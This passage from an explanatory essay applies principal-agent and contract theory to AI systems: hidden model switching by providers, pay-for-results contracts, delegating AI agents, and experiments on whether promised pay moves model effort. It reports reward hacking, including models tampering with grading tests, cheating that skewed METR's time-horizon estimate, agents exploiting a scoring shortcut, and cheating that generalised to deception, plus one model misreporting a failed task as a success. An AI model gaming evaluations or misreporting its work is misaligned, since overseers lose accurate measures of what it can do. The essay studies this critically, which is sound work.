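If the customer could see which model the provider used, she would insist on the strong one, pay a share of 0.30 (the square root of 0.09), and keep 39.2. When she can't see it, a share of 0.30 gets her the cheap model, and she does worse than if she had offered 0.20. To get the strong model, she has to offer 0.36, the lowest share at which the provider finds it worth using. Compared with being able to see the model, she keeps 0.8 less if she knows this threshold, and 8.9 less if she offers 0.30 and assumes she is getting the strong model.

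The number of tokens falls when the provider switches, so a customer who used it to judge effort would draw the wrong conclusion.

Using the cheap model is sometimes best for the customer and provider together. If the customer handed over the full value of the work (b = 1), the provider would weigh all the benefits against all the costs and choose the model that was best for the two of them combined. A strong model that it would reject even then is not worth its cost. Sreenivas and Larson found an example when they fitted the formula to small, freely available language models. On a set of mathematics problems, a DeepSeek model could reach 75% accuracy and a Llama model only 50%. But the DeepSeek model used about 980 tokens before it produced any correct answers, compared with 134 for the Llama model, and at the assumed prices no share of the value would make the DeepSeek model worthwhile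 for the provider.

A learning algorithm then played the provider and found the most profitable choices by trial and error. For the two Llama models on the mathematics problems, it switched at a share of 0.41, where the theory predicted 0.37. Results for most of the other pairs were similarly close. A second algorithm, playing the customer, also learned to offer about the right share.

These results show that the calculation works for a profit-maximising provider on tasks with known answers, but they aren't evidence about real providers. Sreenivas and Larson set the price of the stronger model themselves, usually at a level that would produce a switch, and they gave the learning algorithm inputs taken from the theory's profit formula. Their main model also assumes checking the work is free.

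### Paying for outcomes

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen see three possible futures for outcome-based pricing. If providers compete mainly on performance, charging for computation may survive. If a few providers dominate, only customers with enough bargaining power will be able to negotiate payment by results. Alternatively, outcome-based pricing may spread because customers like it. Amazon already recommends it in its guidance for businesses, giving the example of a recruitment service that charges one fee for each candidate it successfully screens and another for each hire.

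A provider with thousands of customers can bear the risk of a bad result much more easily than Holmstrom's repairman, so the usual objection to strong incentives is weaker here. In the example above, the provider could pay the customer 40 in advance and keep the full value of the work. It would use 482 tokens on the strong model and make a profit of 15.5. Both sides would be better off than under the best sharing contract, and the outcome would be first-best.

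Paying by results requires both sides to agree on what the work was worth, and the measure they use can distort effort, as bonuses for human workers do. For example, a fee per hire rewards filling posts, even with people who leave after a month.

Checking quality costs money too, so a contract can save money by requiring checks on only some answers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Eden Saig and colleagues in which a provider secretly chose among three older OpenAI models. The customer could see the length of an answer for free, or pay for a stronger model to write a reference answer for comparison. Under the best contract, the customer paid 3 cents for any long answer without checking it, but checked every short answer and paid 47 cents for the good ones. The customer gained 14% more than under the best simpler contract, which based payment on length alone.

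The calculation used existing data on how often each model writes long answers, and the provider could choose only the model. A real provider could also tell the cheapest model to write more. Length was informative because nobody had yet paid for it, like school test scores before teachers earned bonuses for them. The gap between 3 and 47 cents would reduce the incentive to pad answers, but a provider whose short answers usually failed the check would still gain by padding them.

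### AI systems that delegate

An AI system can also be the principal when it divides a job and passes the parts to other systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for markets where this is common. The central rule is that a system should delegate a task only if it can verify the result. If it can't, it should split the task further until a test or formal proof can check each part.

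Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design give this rule some support, since separating measurable work from the rest allows strong incentives for the measurable part. The results also show the rule's limit. A program might have 20 parts that each pass their tests, but any of the 190 pairs of parts could still fail to work together, and splitting the job further creates more pairs. Someone still has to judge the whole program, possibly without a reliable test.

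Tomašev and colleagues follow contract theory more closely in other proposals. They recommend that the two sides agree on monitoring before the work starts, and that contracts protect the agent as well as the principal, for example by compensating the agent if a task is cancelled. For short, routine tasks with little at stake, they expect the overhead of these arrangements to outweigh the benefit, so a system should do the work without them.

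In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that principal-agent theory applies even when a supervising system and its subordinates are part of the same product. The supervisor usually doesn't see everything a subordinate has read, can't interpret its internal parameters, and may never see its reasoning. If the subordinate also has goals of its own, both conditions for an agency problem hold.

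Software makes some of this information easier to get. A developer can record every document an AI subordinate opens and rerun the same task from the same starting point, which no employer can do with a repairman. But reading the records takes work, which the informativeness principle does not account for.

Rauba and colleagues illustrate the remedy with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he digs. Paying him $100 for each find raises her expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money for his own purposes. A subordinate AI system has no such use for money, unless its training has made it act as though it did. If the system belongs to another company, the payment can go to that company, which may respond by using a better model. If it belongs to the same developer, the developer can change its instructions or training directly, but then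 has to choose a reward again.

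## Tests and operating records of AI systems

An AI system has learned from a great deal of writing in which people work harder for tips and bonuses, so it might act as though it wanted money even though it has no bank account. A researcher can easily test this by giving the system the same task with and without a promise of payment in the prompt and comparing the results.

### Promises of pay

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a grid. Each model did each task 20 times under each set of instructions. Average accuracy was 68.1% when the models were told there was no pay and 68.6% when they were promised $0.50 for every correct answer. When they were also told that they were human participants, accuracy was 68.6%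 with or without pay.

Each average covers 3,680 answers, so a true effect of more than about two percentage points would probably have shown up. In Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment, paying students one shekel per answer raised their scores by a little over a fifth, which would be about 15 points here. The models got every addition problem right, so they had no room to improve there, but they solved only 25% of the sudoku puzzles, so easy tasks don't explain the result either.

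Tips and threats had no reliable effect on how accurately AI models answered difficult questions. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked five models 298 difficult science and engineering questions, putting each question 25 times with each version of the prompt. Some versions offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and others threatened the model with a punch or a report to HR. Overall accuracy hardly changed. An email threatening to shut the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models, but only because they discussed the email instead of answering the question.

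Accuracy on single questions rose by up to 36 percentage points and fell by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues concluded that a prompt can have large but unpredictable effects on particular questions. Chance may explain many of these swings. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least 36 points in 1–2% of comparisons, and the design allows thousands of comparisons.

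In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) measured more than accuracy and found more of a response to incentives. They gave five models, most of them from 2024, about 1,300 tasks, including explaining code and counting to a billion. A promise of $1,000 raised the models' ratings of their own motivation and made them more likely to pick a task when choosing between two, but it didn't reliably improve their work. Threatening a loss of money had a larger effect than promising a gain in every model except Llama.

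Discouragement had a more consistent effect. A prompt that called the task meaningless made every model's work shorter and worse, and a prompt that called it futile did similar harm. But the futility prompt ended with "there is no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could reasonably treat as a request for less work. A model that tries to give a good answer by default also has more room to do worse than to do better.

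Models did better on tasks they had rated as more motivating, with average correlations between 0.33 and 0.41. The test's design weakens this evidence of motivation. No language model can finish some of the tasks, and a model may rate such a task as less motivating because it can't do it. The work was also graded by another language model, which may mistake length for effort.

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can write more or less of it. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain their result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed process. Their experiment capped reasoning and answer together at 2,048 tokens, which may have left the models little room to work longer for the money.

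The result also matters for research on people. Belotti and colleagues found that the best models could answer 20 questions for less than $0.25 on average, while a participant paid at a typical online rate would earn that much for one correct answer. Suppose a bonus raises people's output by 20%, but a quarter of the participants secretly use an AI system whose output doesn't respond to pay. If both groups would produce the same amount without the bonus, the researcher will measure a rise of only 15%. If the bonus tempts more people to use AI, the measured rise could instead be too large.

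### What a promise can mean to a system nobody pays

Nobody paid these models, so the promise of payment could affect them only as text. It may have served as a clue about the job, like the bonus from which the repairman concluded that the machine was rusted. Someone who offers $1,000 for an answer presumably wants a thorough one, and a model trained to please users may respond by writing more, even if it doesn't want money.

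A model may also be continuing a pattern from its training text, in which people often sound more eager after an offer of money. Some of the ratings in the study by Nahum and colleagues are hard to explain otherwise. The models rated their motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter as high, which human participants expected of people but not of AI systems. A language model can't do that work, so it is unclear what such a rating could describe.

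Choosing the paid task is easier to explain than working harder on it. A promise of payment can change which of two tasks a model chooses without requiring it to do more work, and in the choice experiment the researchers stopped each model before it did the task it had picked.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) states that an offer can change an agent's best action only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets or what it believes. A promise that nobody will keep can change only beliefs. Su therefore proposes rewarding AI agents for verified results with things they use, such as computing time, access to a stronger model or permission to send emails.

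### Words and resources

Su tested how prompt wording and resources affected performance on 60 office tasks, such as finding a time when several people could meet. A cheap model did the tasks with a neutral prompt, then with a prompt saying its bonus and continued employment depended on success. In two other conditions, the system sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with a larger reasoning budget, checked every answer and allowed one retry.

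| Condition | Tasks done correctly, out of 60 | Cost relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, neutral prompt | 54 | 1.0 |
| Cheap model, bonus message | 52 | 1.1 |
| More resources, neutral prompt | 60 | 4.8 |
| More resources, bonus message | 60 | 4.5 |

The bonus message had no detectable effect, while the extra resources eliminated the failures. But three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the cheap model almost never failed at them, so the wording could have made a difference only on the 15 scheduling tasks. The extra resources also cost more than they were worth on these tasks. With a neutral prompt, they reduced the value produced per unit of cost from 6.64 to 1.62.

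The experiment didn't test an incentive as Su defines it, because the system allocated resources by the value of the task rather than the agent's past results. An agent given a stronger model and a second attempt will succeed more often whether or not it responds to the prospect of earning them.

The bonus message also gave the cheap model an incentive to misreport its failures, but the model reported success on only one of the eight tasks it failed. This is encouraging, but eight failures are too few to show that a model is honest, and the tasks were short and easy to check.

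Su defines incentive elasticity, a measure of how an agent responds, as the percentage change in value per unit of cost divided by the percentage change in whatever the principal adjusts. So far he has estimated it only in a simulation.

| Change in the simulation | Change in value per unit of cost | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus raised by 50% | +1.7% | 0.04 |
| Reasoning raised by 77% | −22.9% | −0.30 |
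| Permissions cut by 73% | −74.6% | 1.03 |

Su wrote the rule by which the simulated agent responds to pay, so these figures reflect his assumptions and not the behaviour of any existing AI system. The elasticity would also be a flawed measure in a real test. A repairman whose employer takes away his spanner will mend fewer machines however hard he tries, and the elasticity will be large. If a bonus leads an agent to use 20% more computing time and produce 20% more value, the elasticity will be zero even though the agent has responded. To find out whether an incentive works, a principal has to measure changes in the agent's choices separately from changes in what the agent is able to do.

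### Helping a teammate at a cost

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, separated what models choose to do from what they are able to do by giving them a simple decision whose payoffs they could calculate. In the game, two agents each pick from several options, one of which is unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but its partner can, by giving up a private reward of 0.35 and losing a further amount, k. The partner can then post a warning. Like the Indian teachers who shared a school bonus, the agent that helps takes the whole loss and gets only part of the benefit.

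In one experiment, the partner was a script that always did its part, so the team succeeded if and only if the model helped. Success was worth 1 to the team, of which the model received a share, b. Helping therefore changed the model's own payoff by

b − 0.35 − k

and the team's total by 0.65 − k. If k is 0.1, the team gains 0.55 from the model's help, but a model that follows its own payoff will help only when its share is above 0.45.

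Three models switched from not helping to helping at a share very close to the predicted one. The table shows how often they helped near that point. Each figure is based on 405 decisions.

| Model | Helping costs it 0.05 | Helping makes no difference to it | Helping gains it 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

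Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, compared with 46.3% for Opus. Fable 5 did so even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first, which looks like mission motivation.

A constant concern for the partner can't explain what Opus did. It would lower the share at which Opus began to help, much as mission motivation reduces the bonus an agent needs. But Opus helped in only 15% of the decisions where the loss was 0.05, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger.

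Fable's willingness to help also depended on the setting. When two copies played the whole game together, Fable tried to help 56% of the time when k was zero, 6% of the time at 0.15 and never at 0.40. No pair succeeded at any value of k. An employer who had seen only the experiment with the scripted partner would have concluded that Fable was the most devoted agent available.

GPT-5.6 Sol changed in the opposite direction. In the full game, an agent whose partner helps gets 0.65 − k if it helps too, and 0.50 if it keeps its private reward instead. The agent therefore gets more by not helping when k is above 0.15, but the two agents together get more by helping each other as long as k is below 0.30. Sol still helped 70% of the time when k was 0.30, although it had followed its own payoff almost exactly in the other experiment.

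The payoffs in both experiments were numbers in a prompt, and a model can maximise a stated number without wanting anything. This may be why the models responded to Malenfant's payoffs but not to a promise of $0.50 for a correct sum. A higher share in Malenfant's game changed which action was best, but payment doesn't change the correct answer to a sum, so a model that can already find that answer has nothing to change.

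### A perfect score without the intended work

Malenfant also used an automatic method that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score in the game. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the agent team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of decisions in which the agents looked up each other's hidden danger fell from 51% to 0.3%.

The new instructions reflected a pattern in the game. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value, so an agent could choose correctly by taking the second highest. The scoring favoured this shortcut because, with k at its usual 0.1, an agent that helped could score at most 0.55, while one that knew the answer without help could also keep its private reward and score 1.

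Malenfant then changed where the unsafe option was, without changing the instructions again.

| Position of the unsafe option | Success with original instructions | Success with rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the highest-valued option | 22% | 100% |
| Unrelated to value | 89% | 12.5% |
| Always the lowest-valued option | 100% | 0% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have deployed the worse set of instructions. Changing the game served the same purpose as retesting the Chicago classrooms, where only the gains from real learning remained.

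The shortcut was common but not inevitable. Three separate attempts to improve the instructions for Opus all reached 100%, one by having the agents help every time and two by using the shortcut. The open model OLMo3.1-32B reached 91%, with its agents looking up the hidden danger in 98% of decisions. Agents that will cope with a change in their work can therefore get the same final score as agents that won't.

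It is debatable whether to call this reward hacking. Under the original rules, the agents made the right choices, and with less effort than by helping each other. The shortcut did harm only if the rules changed or the developer wanted agents that shared information.

Malenfant addressed this problem by changing the evidence used for scoring. For each case, he created four versions that looked identical to the agents but differed in which option was unsafe, and he judged the instructions by their worst result across the four. No rule based on visible values can succeed in all four versions. With this method, Muse and Opus helped each other and succeeded whichever option was unsafe. Smaller models still often failed to use warnings they received. The method depends on the developer knowing which hidden facts to vary, and in ordinary work she may not.

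### Reward hacking and measured ability

In other cases the score rises while the work gets worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this behaviour in language models and in systems that also handle images or use software. Models trained on people's ratings tend to write long answers and agree with the user. Replacing people with an AI judge makes rating cheaper, but the model can then learn the judge's mistakes.

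Flattery has no effect on automatic checks, such as a program that compares an answer with the correct one, but these checks usually cover only the result. A model that guesses the right answer and makes up an argument for it will get the same score as one that worked the problem out. Systems that can edit files or run programs have also raised their scores by interfering with the tests that grade them.

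Reward hacking makes an AI system's ability harder to measure, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Sol's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the system cheated.

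The range is so wide partly because a modest change in success rate can move a time horizon a lot. Suppose a system's success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles, and reaches 50% at 11.3 hours when cheating counts as failure. If the system also cheats in 23% of attempts at every length, counting those attempts as successes moves the 50% point by 4.6 doublings, to about 270 hours. These rates are invented, but they show that the scoring rule can largely determine the result even when a system cheats in a minority of attempts.

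Counting cheating as failure may understate the system's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks properly, while counting cheating as success credits the system with work it didn't do. A customer who wants the work done should give more weight to the lower score, which counts cheating as failure, because cheating leaves the work undone whether or not the system could have done it.

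### Shortcuts that spread

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the tests, including by deceiving people. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, suggest that a system that learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task can carry that approach into other work, and that the resulting behaviour can survive later safety training.

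When Anthropic's training instructions told the model that taking such shortcuts was acceptable, it still took them, but it misbehaved much less elsewhere than it did without that permission. Cheating earned a reward in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. One explanation is that a model learns to disregard what people want when it cheats against instructions, but learns only how to pass a test when cheating is allowed.

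Theories of crowding out also hold that a reward's meaning can matter more than its size, and that its effect can spread to related activities. Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people judge their own character by what they remember doing resembles the suggested explanation for the model's behaviour.

The comparison fails because the harms have different causes. Crowding out can happen even when a principal pays for the behaviour she wants, such as giving blood or arriving on time. Anthropic's model received rewards for behaviour its developer didn't want. A closer human parallel would be a teacher who got away with changing answer sheets and then began to falsify the attendance register. He would have learned to be dishonest, but his enjoyment of teaching need not have changed.

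The remedies also differ. A principal who fears crowding out can withdraw the bonus, although withdrawing an incentive doesn't always restore the old behaviour, as day-care centres in Haifa found. Ending a training reward leaves the changed system as it is, so the developer has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. She can also permit the cheating so that it does less damage, an option few employers would consider. An employer who told his staff that they could falsify their results would probably get more false results. Permission is useful in training because the developer is trying to limit what the system learns from shortcuts she has failed to block, but it doesn't make the score accurate.

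A direct test for crowding out in an AI system would reward only work done properly. Researchers could start with a model that does a task well without any reward for it. They would train one copy with an accurate reward, give another copy the same amount of training on the same examples without a reward, and compare the two on related tasks that had never earned a reward. If the rewarded copy did worse, the reward would have caused the harm, as it did for the nursery-school children promised a certificate for drawing. If only copies rewarded for cheating did worse, the problem would be the inaccurate score.
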